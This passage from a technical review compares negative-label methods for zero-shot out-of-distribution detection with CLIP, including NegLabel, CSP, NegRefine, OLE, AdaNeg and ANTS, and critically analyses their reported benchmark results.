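The two values of 94.68% are identical because both tests use the same images and the same combined list, and swapping ID and OOD turns every score into one minus itself. The result for the house-number images is more informative. Their classes are the ten digits, but one general word was enough for almost perfect detection because nothing in CIFAR looks like a number.

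Fort and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on photographs of the outliers, using features from a different pretrained network. Without fine-tuning that network on CIFAR-100, they reached an AUROC of 93.25% with three photographs per outlier class and 95.73% with ten. CLIP's AUROC of 94.68% is between these. The networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a correct class name seems to help about as much as several photographs.

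Esmaeilpour and colleagues object that nobody has these names in practice, but the experiment can still show how well detection could work with better names. Jiang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet-1k, once with τ = 1, the value they say Fort and colleagues used, and once with τ = 0.01. The table gives FPR95, with the average AUROC in the last row.

| OOD set | NegLabel | True names, τ = 1 | True names, τ = 0.01 |
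|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 7.73% | 1.47% |
| SUN | 20.53% | 75.54% | 7.11% |
| Places | 35.59% | 86.14% | 25.32% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 87.39% | 24.88% |
| Average | 25.40% | 64.20% | 14.69% |
| Average AUROC | 94.21% | 84.91% | 96.88% |

With τ = 1, the true outlier names perform worse than MCM, which uses no outlier names. At that temperature, one perfect match hardly changes the score, as with EOE without its penalty. Good names therefore help little unless the score responds to the best matches.

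With τ = 0.01, using the true names removes more than 40% of NegLabel's remaining errors. Nearly all of the improvement comes from SUN, Places and Textures. On iNaturalist, the mined words already do almost as well as the true names, so better names would barely help.

Cao and colleagues supply the true names in more kinds of tests. The next table gives the FPR95 results. Using the true names improves on MCM, and the last column shows how much of that improvement EOE achieves with names from GPT-3.5.

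| ID classes | OOD classes | MCM | EOE | True names | Share achieved by EOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00% | 4.20% | 0.20% | 17% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 17.40% | 13.93% | 0.20% | 20% |
| Half of the food classes | The other half | 43.38% | 37.95% | 11.34% | 17% |
| Half of the pet breeds | The other half | 63.92% | 52.55% | 29.17% | 33% |
| Half of the car models | The other half | 83.99% | 76.83% | 58.31% | 28% |
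| Half of the bird species | The other half | 83.58% | 74.74% | 61.23% | 40% |
| ImageNet-1k | Places | 44.71% | 30.16% | 13.24% | 46% |
| ImageNet-1k | Textures | 57.85% | 57.53% | 24.29% | 1% |

In near OOD detection, almost all of the difficulty is in finding the right names. CLIP can distinguish the classes of ImageNet-10 from those of ImageNet-20 nearly perfectly when it is given all the class names, but EOE's suggested names achieve at most a fifth of the improvement that the actual names do. The results for food are similar but less extreme.

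For birds, however, the detector accepts 61.23% of the OOD images even when the list contains the correct name of every species. No language model or dictionary can improve on a complete list of correct names, so the limit is probably CLIP's ability to tell the species apart. Detection is nearly as poor for cars. A model that recognises species better, or photographs of the ID classes, would probably help more than further work on the names.

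These figures are not strict ceilings, because they also depend on the score. On Places, using the true names gives an FPR95 of 25.32% in Jiang and colleagues' experiment and 13.24% in Cao and colleagues'. Some of the remaining errors may not be real errors, since a fair number of the pictures in SUN, Places and Textures contain ImageNet classes, and a detector is arguably right to accept those pictures.

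### Are the answers already in the dictionary?

A large word list may contain the names of the test classes, such as "forest" and "iceberg" from SUN. NegLabel would then have some of the information that makes Fort and colleagues' experiment unrealistic. Jiang and colleagues defend a large list as fair by comparing it with CLIP's training data. *CLIPScope* (2024) describes another detector that mines outlier labels from a corpus. It repeats this defence and adds that any overlap with the true names shows that the mining works. It also notes that a shorter list is less likely to contain those names.

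The size of the list matters. In the experiment with true names, the valuable information is which names to use and, just as important, which tens of thousands to leave out. A dictionary does not provide that information, and NegMining has to choose names using only the ID labels.

However, this defence shows only that the method doesn't cheat, not that the benchmark is representative. Forests and icebergs have common names, and so do most things that people photograph and collect into public datasets. A factory's inspection system might have to reject a new kind of defect that no dictionary lists. If NegLabel works because the outliers' true names are on its list, its benchmark results will overstate its performance on such a task. The same concern applies to the names EOE gets from GPT-3.5.

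The obvious test is to delete the OOD class names and their synonyms from WordNet and rerun the detector, but Jiang and colleagues do not report doing this. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* replaces WordNet with the Common-20K word list and with the part-of-speech list, and finds that its method's improvements hold. This is a weaker test, because any list of ordinary English words is likely to include OOD class names such as "forest".

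In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, 100 random words gave an average FPR95 of 20.08% on iNaturalist, compared with 32.20% for MCM. Some of that improvement may come from the different score and temperature, but very little of it can come from the true class names. The candidate pool has about 79,000 words, so a random draw of 100 includes any particular one with a probability of about 0.13%. Even if all 110 plant classes of iNaturalist were in WordNet, only about one draw in eight would contain any of their names.

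With 10,000 mined words, FPR95 on the same plants is 1.91%. The random draws cannot show how much of this further improvement depends on exact plant names. Related words such as "leaf" or "shrub" might be enough, as "submarine" was for the locomotive. If so, NegLabel should also reject a plant whose name is not in the dictionary.

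## What is wrong with mined word lists, and how can they be repaired?

NegMining ranks candidate words only by their distance from the ID labels. A word far from most ID labels can still fit an ID photograph, or it can fit no photograph at all. Later papers trace five faults to this selection method and propose repairs that require no task images and no training of a new network.

### Five faults

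Three of the faults cause false matches. Ansari and colleagues show ImageNet photographs that CLIP matches more strongly to a negative label than to the correct class name. The last column gives the negative label's softmax weight relative to the ID label's, with τ = 0.01.

| Picture | Cosine with the ID label | Cosine with a negative label | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | "daisy", 0.319 | "blue-eyed african daisy", 0.348 | 18 |
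| Beach | "beach", 0.275 | "costa rica", 0.315 | 55 |
| Bee on a flower | "bee", 0.302 | "tickseed sunflower", 0.319 | 5.5 |
| Leaf-shaped necklace | "necklace", 0.289 | "pinnate-leaved item", 0.291 | 1.2 |

The daisy picture matches a subtype of its own class. Cosine similarity measures how close two names are, but not whether one is a kind of the other. Using the 5th percentile lets subtypes into the list, and CLIP tends to score specific names higher, so it can match an image to a subtype instead of its class name.

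The beach picture matches the proper name "Costa Rica", though it doesn't show Costa Rica. Ansari and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data often linked the country with pictures of beaches.

The bee and necklace pictures each match two correct labels. Deleting "tickseed sunflower" would help with the bee, but the detector would lose a label that helps it reject pictures of flowers.

One such label cannot cause a rejection by itself, but a whole family of similar words can. Ansari and colleagues follow NegLabel in splitting the labels into 100 groups, and in their example the detector accepts images that score at least 0.91. A false match in one group lowers an image's score by at most 0.01, so the detector rejects an image that would otherwise score 1 only if it has strong false matches in about ten groups. The beach picture may well have that many, because WordNet contains the names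 of many seaside places.

The other two faults fill the list with labels that contribute little. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, point to synonyms such as "smartphone", "mobile phone" and "cellphone", which all match the same pictures. They also point to rare words that CLIP cannot connect with any picture, such as "metaphysics" and "Lyapunov condition", a term from probability theory. A word can also be useless because nothing in the test images resembles it, as with an astronomical term when the images show household objects.

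### Why a larger dictionary may not help

Chen and colleagues start from Jiang and colleagues' simplified detector, in which adding labels always helps. They revise it to account for the drop in performance once the list includes words closer to the ID labels.

Suppose the pool has M words and the detector uses a share r of them. Chen and colleagues let the average match rate for ID images rise with r, from q₀ to the rate for OOD images, q₂. If it rises in a straight line, and the threshold accepts half of the ID images, their result simplifies to

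FPR50 = Φ( −√(rM) · (1 − r) · (q₂ − q₀) / σ )

where σ is the standard deviation that one label contributes to an OOD image's count. The factor √(rM) is the benefit of more labels, and (1 − r) is the cost of using worse ones. Their product is largest when r is one third. At that point, detection improves with a larger pool and with a higher match rate for OOD images.

A larger dictionary increases M, but its rare words lower q₂, and its synonyms break the assumption that labels match independently. Chen and colleagues conclude that new labels should often match OOD images and not duplicate the old labels.

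The model explains the rise and fall better than it predicts the best share. On the usual ImageNet-1k benchmark, NegLabel does best with roughly a seventh of WordNet. On the four OOD sets that Ansari and colleagues use, NegLabel's best share is 30%, close to the prediction, but the best share for Chen and colleagues' method is 60%. The model also assumes that distant words match OOD images as often as other words do, but Jiang and colleagues found that using the 100 farthest words detects almost nothing, while using 100 random words works well.

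Chen and colleagues compared lists of about 17,000, 70,000 and 319,000 nouns and adjectives, and found that more words did not consistently improve detection. But going from a small list to a medium one can help a lot. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* reports that NegLabel's average FPR95 is 48.06% with Common-20K, the smallest list, and 25.40% with WordNet, the medium one. Most of the difference comes from the plant images of iNaturalist, where FPR95 falls from 65.43% to 1.91%. Words like "leaf" are surely among the 20,000 most common in English, so general plant words do not seem to be enough for NegLabel, unless NegMining left them out.

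### Adjectives joined to broad categories

Chen and colleagues address this by inventing labels. Most WordNet nouns are specific names without a modifier, such as "cat" or "wallet". The invented labels instead combine a modifier with a very general noun, as in "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place". Chen and colleagues call the collection of these phrases the conjugated semantic pool (CSP).

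A phrase such as "white creature" covers pictures from different classes that share a property, whereas a noun such as "cat" covers pictures of one class with different properties. The negative list may have no name for a white peacock, or CLIP may match the name poorly, but "white creature" can still draw probability away from the ID labels.

The method joins every adjective in WordNet to a noun chosen at random from 14 general ones: area, creature, environment, item, landscape, object, pattern, place, scene, space, structure, thing, view and vista. These phrases replace the bare adjectives in NegLabel's candidate pool. NegMining then ranks the phrases and nouns together and keeps the 15% farthest from the ID classes. If many ID classes are animals, it can leave out "white creature" for being too close to them. The score and the grouping are the same as in NegLabel. Chen and colleagues also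 average the text embeddings from several templates instead of using only "The nice {label}."

On the ImageNet-1k benchmark, CSP lowers the average FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.40% to 17.51% and raises AUROC from 94.21% to 95.76%. CSP's figures are averages over ten random pairings of adjectives and nouns, and the results hardly differ between pairings. The ablation below uses a single pairing and is measured in FPR95. All rows except the first use the averaged templates.

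| Candidate pool | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel as published | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| Nouns | 1.40% | 16.63% | 33.90% | 57.62% | 27.39% |
| Bare adjectives | 14.00% | 31.82% | 40.23% | 40.89% | 31.74% |
| CSP phrases | 13.94% | 17.58% | 32.43% | 18.74% | 20.67% |
| Nouns and bare adjectives | 1.51% | 16.52% | 32.00% | 47.39% | 24.36% |
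| Nouns and CSP phrases | 1.54% | 13.82% | 29.69% | 25.78% | 17.71% |

With the new templates, NegLabel's own pool of nouns and bare adjectives reaches an FPR95 of 24.36%, so the templates account for only about one point of the gain. Adding general nouns to the adjectives lowers FPR95 by another 6.65 points. The improvement is largest on Textures, whose close-ups of surfaces fit few ordinary nouns but might fit a phrase such as "striped pattern". On iNaturalist, the nouns alone do slightly better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CSP needs OOD images with varied visual properties, and iNaturalist's pictures of plants look much alike.

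They also measured the average probability that labels of each kind receive on OOD images. A CSP phrase gets about 11 times as much as an original label on Textures and about two and a half times as much on SUN and Places, but less than a quarter as much on iNaturalist. The gains from CSP follow the same order, which supports the explanation that CSP works by matching OOD images more often.

The evidence that the phrases add something new is weaker. Only 3.94% of the original labels have a closer neighbour among the phrases than among the other original labels. This figure compares texts with texts, but the model requires labels to match images independently. For example, "snow" and "white landscape" can be fairly different phrases and still match the same photographs.

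The 14 general nouns also suit this benchmark well. "Landscape", "place", "scene", "view" and "vista" describe SUN and Places, and "pattern" describes Textures. Chen and colleagues report that many other sets of nouns also work, but the benchmark itself is flawed. Ansari and colleagues report that manual checks of samples found that 59.5% of pictures from Places, 26.2% from SUN and 25.6% from Textures could belong to an ImageNet class. CSP accepts only 29.32% of the Places pictures. If the sample is representative, CSP must reject at least half of the Places pictures that could belong to an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counts these rejections as successes.

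Ansari and colleagues therefore replaced those three sets with OpenImage-O, NINCO and Clean, a set of pictures that people had checked by hand. On these sets and iNaturalist, CSP's average FPR95 is 34.47%, only 0.64 points below NegLabel's 35.11%. Most of CSP's large advantage on the older benchmark thus seems to depend on scenes and textures, mislabelled pictures, or both.

### NegRefine

Ansari and colleagues propose NegRefine, which starts with the negative labels that CSP selects. It filters out proper names and subtypes, and its new score accounts for images that match both in-distribution and negative labels.

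The filter uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to check each negative label in two steps:

1. It prompts the model to say whether the label is a proper noun, and deletes the label if the answer is yes.
2. It uses CLIP's text encoder to find the ten ID labels closest to the negative label. For each of them, it asks the model whether the negative label is a subcategory, and deletes the label after any yes.

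Limiting the second step to ten ID labels avoids a thousand questions per word. On ImageNet-1k, the filter deletes 1,749 proper names, including "budapest" and "golden gate bridge", and 307 subtypes, including "morchella" (a mushroom) and "tandoor" (a stove). These deletions make up about 24% of the list. Ansari and colleagues argue that deleting proper names does little harm, because a general word such as "island" will still match an OOD picture of Tobago. This is reasonable as long as NegMining has kept the general word.

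WordNet has its own hierarchy of general and specific terms, but Ansari and colleagues found it unreliable for this purpose. It places "african daisy" on the same level as "daisy", and it divides mushrooms between two branches. The choice of language model hardly mattered among four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, whose average FPR95 ranged from 30.04% to 30.26%.

The filter cannot help with the bee on the flower, since "tickseed sunflower" is neither a proper name nor a kind of bee. The new score therefore tests whether the two labels describe the picture better together. It takes the five ID labels and the five negative labels with the highest cosines and forms all 25 phrases of the type "bee and tickseed sunflower". With tᵢⱼ for the image's cosine with the joint phrase and nⱼ for its cosine with the negative label alone:

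S_MM(x) = maxᵢⱼ exp(tᵢⱼ/τ) / [ exp(tᵢⱼ/τ) + exp(nⱼ/τ) ]

Adding the ID label to the phrase should raise the cosine if the picture really shows what the label names, and otherwise leave it about the same or lower it. The table shows two of the ID pictures and an OOD picture from NINCO. The last column is derived from the rise in cosine for the pair shown.

| Picture | Negative label alone | Joint phrase | Rise | S_MM from this pair |
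|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee on a flower (ID) | 0.319 | 0.344 | 0.025 | 0.92 |
| Leaf-shaped necklace (ID) | 0.291 | 0.340 | 0.049 | 0.99 |
| NINCO picture (OOD) | not stated here | not stated here | 0.016 | 0.83 |

The final score is NegLabel's score plus twice S_MM. It can reach 3, and the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 2.85.

S_MM is never above 1, so an image needs a NegLabel score of at least 0.85 to reach the new threshold of 2.85. The old threshold was 0.91, so adding S_MM can reverse the rejection of an ID image only if its NegLabel score is between 0.85 and 0.91. An image with many false matches stays rejected. An accepted image must also have an S_MM of at least 0.925, which requires a rise in cosine of about 0.025. The NINCO picture passes the old test but fails the new one because its total can be at most 2.66. S_MM thus acts largely as a second test that every image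 must pass, although Ansari and colleagues present it as an adjustment for ID images with several matches.

The next table gives FPR95 on their four OOD sets, with ImageNet-1k as ID.

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 35.11% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 34.47% |
| CSP with the filter | 1.28% | 24.93% | 35.37% | 65.93% | 31.88% |
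| CSP with S_MM | 1.74% | 26.23% | 35.26% | 63.57% | 31.70% |
| NegRefine (both) | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 30.12% |

Each part helps by itself, and together they lower the average by 4.99 points compared with NegLabel. Their effects overlap, since the two separate gains over CSP add up to 5.36 points but the combined gain is 4.35. NegRefine still accepts more than six in ten NINCO images.

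S_MM needs several labels of each kind to work. With only the best ID label and the best negative label, the average FPR95 is 36.86%, worse than with the filter alone. With three to ten labels of each kind, it stays between 30.1% and 30.6%. Averaging over the 25 phrases instead of taking the maximum also makes detection worse. Ansari and colleagues also tried comparing labels with small patches of the image, which might separate a bee from its flower. S_MM worked better at every weight they tested, perhaps because patches cannot separate a necklace from its own shape.

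NegRefine helps less when the ID list is short. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, its FPR95 is 3.89%, slightly worse than CSP's 3.30%. Ten varied classes have few subtypes in WordNet, so the filter has little to correct.

### Outlier label exposure

Ding's outlier label exposure (OLE) method replaces the word list with a few average embeddings instead of deleting individual words. Synonyms such as "smartphone" and "cellphone" should fall into the same cluster and count only once.

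OLE starts with 11,508 nouns from the internet. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, a standard clustering method, to their text embeddings and takes the centres of 500 clusters as prototypes. It then keeps the 50 prototypes with the lowest cosine similarity to their closest ID label. Closeness to even one ID label can therefore rule out a prototype, whereas NegMining's 5th percentile allows closeness to a few.

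The remaining prototypes may be so far from the ID labels that they leave a gap in between. OLE fills the gap with artificial points. It divides the ID labels into five clusters and picks the 30 labels in each that lie farthest from the others. It then mixes each of these 150 labels, e, with its closest prototype, o:

õ = (1 − α)·o + α·e

where α is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the new point always lies closer to the prototype. The detector adds all 200 points to the softmax as outlier labels, although none of them is the embedding of an actual word.

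Ding tested OLE on top of CLIPN, a version of CLIP with a second text encoder for negated descriptions. OLE requires no training, but CLIPN's developers trained this encoder on a large auxiliary dataset. The table gives averages over the usual four OOD sets for ImageNet-1k.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPN | 31.10% | 93.10% |
| With all the nouns | 35.60% | 91.82% |
| With prototypes | 31.45% | 92.71% |
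| With the nouns far from the ID labels | 32.73% | 92.32% |
| With prototypes far from the ID labels | 26.51% | 94.23% |
| With the artificial points as well | 24.12% | 94.51% |

Adding the raw nouns makes CLIPN worse, and neither clustering nor distance filtering alone fully fixes this. Ding blames synonyms of the ID labels and the large number of outlier labels. But a raw list isn't always harmful, since Jiang and colleagues found that using 10,000 random WordNet words improved on MCM. CLIPN is a much stronger baseline than MCM, so random words have less room to improve it and false matches can do more harm.

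OLE's 24.12% is slightly better than NegLabel's 25.40%, but Ding does not compare the two methods, and OLE benefits from CLIPN's extra encoder. Without a test on ordinary CLIP, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the prototypes.

Ding's experiment also addresses the suspicion that word lists work because they contain the test classes. Ding first removed every noun that overlapped with the class names of the OOD sets. FPR95 on iNaturalist still fell from CLIPN's 23.94% to 7.61%. With class names from ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, filtered the same way, it fell to 0.89%. Rejecting these plants therefore doesn't require their exact names, although the lists probably still contained the names of closely related plants.

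### Correcting for negatives that are not negative

*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* treats false matches as a sampling problem. Ideally, a detector would draw its negative labels only from words unrelated to any ID class, but it has to draw them from an unlabelled corpus that also contains related words. Selecting by cosine distance does not reliably exclude the related words, so the score is biased.

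The paper models the corpus as a mixture. If π is the share of related words, Q the distribution of all words in the corpus, P⁺ that of related words and P⁻ that of true negatives, then

Q = π·P⁺ + (1 − π)·P⁻, so P⁻ = (Q − π·P⁺) / (1 − π)

The detector can therefore estimate the average weight of a true negative without identifying any. It takes the average weight of corpus words, subtracts π times the average weight of related words, and rescales the result. Let A be the sum of exp(sᵢ/τ) over the ID labels, U the average of the same exponential over m corpus words, and V its average over related words. The debiased score is

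S(x) = A / [ A + m·(U − π·V) / (1 − π) ]

With π = 0, this is NegLabel's score for one group. The true value of π is unknown, and the paper sets it to 0.5.

U and V both require samples. For U, the method measures how close each word in WordNet is to its 100 nearest neighbours and keeps the 12,000 words in the densest regions. For V, it adds a little random noise to a copy of each ID label's embedding. It then divides the corpus words into 100 groups and averages the scores, as NegLabel does.

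On the usual ImageNet-1k benchmark, the method lowers average FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.40% to 22.37% and raises AUROC from 94.21% to 94.52%. FPR95 improves on all four OOD sets, by 0.13 points on iNaturalist and by 3.5 to 4.9 points on the others. The method also lowers NegLabel's FPR95 with other word lists, from 48.06% to 42.78% with Common-20K and from 30.59% to 26.92% with the part-of-speech list. The paper does not compare it with CSP, which has an FPR95 of 17.51% with the same CLIP model and OOD sets.

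The correction itself probably contributes little to these gains. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.001 in each coordinate, so the altered copies are nearly identical to the ID labels. With K ID labels, V is therefore close to A/K. Substituting this into the score gives

S(x) ≈ 1 / [ 1 − mπ/((1 − π)K) + (m/(1 − π)) · U/A ]

NegLabel's score with the same words is 1 / (1 + m·U/A). Both scores fall as U/A rises, so within a group they rank images in almost exactly the same order. With 120 words per group and 1,000 ID labels, the debiased score is about 1 / (0.88 + 240·U/A), so the correction roughly doubles the weight of the corpus words. This can change the order slightly when scores are averaged over groups. But Jiang and colleagues changed the group size by far more than a factor of two, with almost no effect.

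The daisy example shows why the correction fails to remove a specific false match. "African daisy" has a large weight because CLIP matches it to this picture. But the score subtracts an amount based on the ID labels, and that amount is nearly the same fraction of A for every image, whether or not a subtype is on the list.

The gain more likely comes from the choice of words than from the correction, although the paper has no ablation that separates the two. That would be surprising, because the densest 12,000 words are the same for every task and have no connection with the ID labels. Using the densest words also fits poorly with the theory, which assumes a random sample from the corpus. The paper proves that the sampling error shrinks as the samples grow, but at CLIP's usual temperature the bound contains a factor of about e¹⁵⁰, so it guarantees nothing for a list of 12,000 words.

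### Which faults the ablations confirm

The evidence is clearest for subtypes and proper names, because Ansari and colleagues tested each filter separately. With S_MM already in use, removing the 307 subtypes lowered average FPR95 from 31.70% to 30.82%, and removing the 1,749 proper names instead lowered it to 31.09%. The average subtype therefore raises FPR95 about eight times as much as the average proper name. The shorter list is unlikely to explain these gains, since CSP performs slightly better with a somewhat longer one. However, both effects are small, and the results for NINCO and Clean vary by about 0.4 points between runs.

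The ablation is harder to interpret for images with several correct labels. S_MM lowers FPR95 by 2.77 points without the filter and by 1.76 with it, but it changes the score of every image, and Ansari and colleagues do not report separate results for images with several matches. Their experiments show that S_MM is useful, but the bee and necklace examples only illustrate one possible reason.

No experiment removes only the synonyms from the negative list. Clustering in OLE merges synonyms, but it also reduces 11,508 labels to 500, so either change could explain the improvement. The debiased method provides some evidence that synonyms do little harm. Its list should contain more synonyms than NegLabel's, because words in dense regions have many close neighbours, yet the method outperforms NegLabel.

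The case against rare words is also indirect. A label that matches no image barely affects any score, so it does harm mainly by taking the place of a useful label. The strongest evidence is NegLabel's poor result with English Wikipedia titles, but that test changed the whole word list, so it doesn't show how much NegLabel would gain from deleting only the rare words from WordNet.

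## Can the images seen in use improve the choice of names?

NegLabel selects the same negative labels for ImageNet-1k whether the outlier images show plants, forests or cracked paint, so its list suits some outliers much better than others. *AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) measured this mismatch with a ratio that is low when outlier labels are close to the true OOD class names and far from the ID labels. With ImageNet as ID and SUN as OOD, the ratio averaged 0.073 for NegLabel's labels and 0.039 for embeddings that AdaNeg had adapted to the test images.

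Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing information. A collection of ID images shows which words fit the ID classes and should be left off the outlier list. The stream of test images shows what the outliers look like, if the detector can pick them out.

AdaNeg, ClusterMine and the other methods that learn from images seen in use are not strictly zero-shot, although several of their papers call them zero-shot because they need no labelled images and no training. Adapting to the test stream also has the drawback that an image's score depends on which images came before it. ZOC and NegLabel avoid this because they score each image independently.

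### ClusterMine: names from unlabelled ID images

ClusterMine, the method that Adaloglou and colleagues were promoting when they reran NegLabel, does not even need the ID labels. It finds them in a word list by using unlabelled photographs of the ID classes:

1. It groups the photographs into 4,000 clusters according to their CLIP image embeddings.
2. For each photograph, it finds the best-matching word among WordNet's 79,000 nouns and adjectives.
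3. It names each cluster after the word that wins a majority vote among its photographs.

The winning words become the ID labels, and all the other words become outlier labels. The score is the same as NegLabel's. Several clusters can share a winning word, so the 4,000 clusters for ImageNet-1k yield only about 1,500 ID labels. These labels include 76% of the true class names.

The table gives averages over six OOD sets with ViT-H, the large CLIP model. PosMine, a simpler version without clusters, keeps every word that is the best match for at least 100 photographs. PLP (pseudo-label probing) uses the true ID labels. It has CLIP label the photographs and trains a linear classifier on the result.

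| Method | True ID labels | ID photographs | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | yes | no | 92.46% | 35.22% |
| NegLabel, 40,000 labels | yes | no | 92.27% | 35.31% |
| PLP | yes | yes | 94.45% | 27.29% |
| PosMine | no | yes | 94.46% | 26.41% |
| ClusterMine | no | yes | 94.56% | 25.26% |

The three methods that use ID photographs perform almost equally well, so most of ClusterMine's advantage over NegLabel may come from having the photographs rather than from how it chooses names. Clustering also improves little on the simpler PosMine. Its main benefit is that the result depends little on the number of clusters, whereas PosMine's minimum of 100 photographs is hard to choose without outliers to test on.

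Still, photographs seem to be a better guide to names than text. When Adaloglou and colleagues added the 500 WordNet words closest to the 1,000 true class names in CLIP's text space, AUROC with NegLabel's type of score fell slightly, from 93.08% to 92.88%. ClusterMine reached 93.84% with about 1,000 mined names and 94.56% with about 1,500, probably because the photographs expose false matches. If a large cluster of daisy photographs matches "african daisy" best, that phrase becomes an ID label instead of an outlier label.

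The word list still has to contain suitable names. With a part-of-speech list of about 270,000 words, ClusterMine found only 28.4% of the class names and had an AUROC of 92.90%. Adding the missing class names to the list raised the AUROC to 94.10%.

Adaloglou and colleagues also tested ClusterMine on ID images that differ in style or quality from ordinary ImageNet photographs. A good detector should still accept a sketch of a known class.

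| ID test images | NegLabel AUROC | NegLabel FPR95 | ClusterMine AUROC | ClusterMine FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 93.06% | 40.29% | 92.47% | 30.94% |
| Cartoons, graphics and tattoos | 91.70% | 41.42% | 90.78% | 37.50% |
| Photographs that fool trained classifiers | 84.43% | 56.32% | 86.76% | 42.57% |
| Newly collected photographs | 90.49% | 45.38% | 92.70% | 31.87% |
| Blurred or otherwise degraded photographs | 86.33% | 54.87% | 88.94% | 49.21% |

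ClusterMine has the lower FPR95 in every row, although NegLabel has a slightly higher AUROC on sketches and other artwork.

ClusterMine fixes its labels before testing, so it assumes nothing about the test stream, but it does assume that its collection contains only ID images. The vote should remove an occasional outlier. However, a few hundred similar outliers could form their own cluster and add a wrong name to the ID list, since the average ImageNet cluster contains only 320 of the 1.28 million training images.

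### AdaNeg: test images filed under negative labels

AdaNeg starts with the ID labels and NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels. Each label has ten slots, initially empty, for embeddings of test images. When an image arrives, the detector computes its NegLabel score. It treats an image scoring below 0.25 as a likely outlier and stores its embedding under the negative label that fits it best. It treats an image scoring 0.75 or more as a likely ID image and stores its embedding under the best-fitting ID label. It ignores images with scores in between. Once a label's slots are full, the detector discards the embedding with the least certain classification.

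If the detector assigns pictures of steam locomotives to the name "submarine", it can compare the next picture of a locomotive with those pictures as well as with the name.

For this comparison, AdaNeg replaces each label's text embedding with a weighted average. Let v be the new image's embedding and mᵢₗ the embeddings held for label i, including its text embedding. Then

cᵢ = normalised Σₗ exp(−β(1 − cos(v, mᵢₗ))) · mᵢₗ

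with β = 5.5. Stored pictures that resemble the new image get more weight. For example, a picture with a cosine of 0.8 to the new image counts about 16 times as much as a text with a cosine of 0.3. AdaNeg then applies NegLabel's formula to these averages to get a second score, S_A, and adds a tenth of it to the original:

S(x) = S_NegLabel(x) + 0.1 · S_A(x)

The small weight on S_A can still change the ranking because many NegLabel scores are close to 1. Suppose an OOD image has a NegLabel score of 0.97 and an S_A of 0.1, while an ID image has a NegLabel score of 0.93 and an S_A of 0.9. NegLabel incorrectly ranks the OOD image higher. AdaNeg adds 0.1 times S_A, which gives totals of 0.98 for the OOD image and 1.02 for the ID image, so the ID image now ranks higher.

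On the usual ImageNet-1k benchmark, AdaNeg lowers average FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.40% to 18.92%. The drop is large on SUN, from 20.53% to 9.50%, and small on Places, from 35.59% to 34.34%. It is also uneven on OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates near from far OOD sets, where FPR95 falls from 23.73% to 17.31% on far OOD but only from 69.45% to 67.51% on near OOD.

ClusterMine has the opposite strengths with a CLIP model of the same size. Adaloglou and colleagues report an FPR95 of 61.3% on near OOD and 38.8% on far OOD. Photographs of the ID classes may help the detector separate those classes from similar ones, while stored outliers help with images unlike any ID class.

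In a medical test with chest X-rays as ID and CT scans as OOD, AdaNeg raised AUROC from 63.53% to 93.48%, but FPR95 stayed at 100%. Most X-rays now scored above most CT scans, yet about one X-ray in twenty still scored no higher than the lowest-scoring CT scan.

### ANTS: new labels written from test images

AdaNeg adapts the embeddings but keeps the original words. Other methods add new words during testing. TANL, described in *Activation Matters*, searches a word list for labels that respond strongly to confidently classified test images. *ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives likely outliers to a multimodal language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes the labels.

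ANTS first collects past test images with a NegLabel score below 0.9. These include some ID images, so it keeps only the half with the lowest scores. It then builds two lists of outlier labels.

For the first list, the language model describes each likely outlier in fewer than eight words, without using the ID label that CLIP assigned to it. One description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky." These descriptions resemble ZOC's, but ANTS generates them only for likely outliers and also uses them to score later images.

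The descriptions are too general for near OOD, where they may fit an ID image as well as an outlier. For the second list, ANTS therefore finds the 8% of ID classes that CLIP has assigned most often to past test images. It gives the language model an image and its assigned class name, and asks for five other classes that look similar to both. One answer was donut, pastry, muffin, bread and croissant. EOE makes a similar request for every ID class in its near-OOD prompt. Zhu and colleagues argue that outliers usually resemble only some ID classes, so names based on the other classes mainly cause false matches.

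Each list gives a score by NegLabel's formula, S₁ for the descriptions and S₂ for the similar classes. ANTS combines them with a weight that depends on the stored outliers:

S(x) = λ·S₁(x) + (1 − λ)·S₂(x), where λ = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

Here a and b are the averages of S₁ and S₂ over the likely outliers. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, λ is 0.6. The list that rejects these outliers more strongly gets more weight, so the user doesn't have to predict whether outliers will be near or far.

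The ablation uses OpenOOD and gives FPR95.

| Outlier labels | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's word list | 68.18% | 27.34% |
| Descriptions, without selecting likely outliers | 74.48% | 43.87% |
| Descriptions of likely outliers | 73.70% | 19.22% |
| Similar classes for all ID labels | 74.36% | 53.82% |
| Similar classes for selected ID labels | 63.11% | 23.44% |
| Both selected lists, equal weights | 62.05% | 21.65% |
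| Both selected lists, adaptive weight | 60.98% | 15.38% |

Without selection, both lists are worse than NegLabel's mined words. Descriptions of ID images become outlier labels that fit other ID images, much as "coffee" fits espresso in ZOC. The language model therefore produces useful names only if the detector selects the right images and classes for it.

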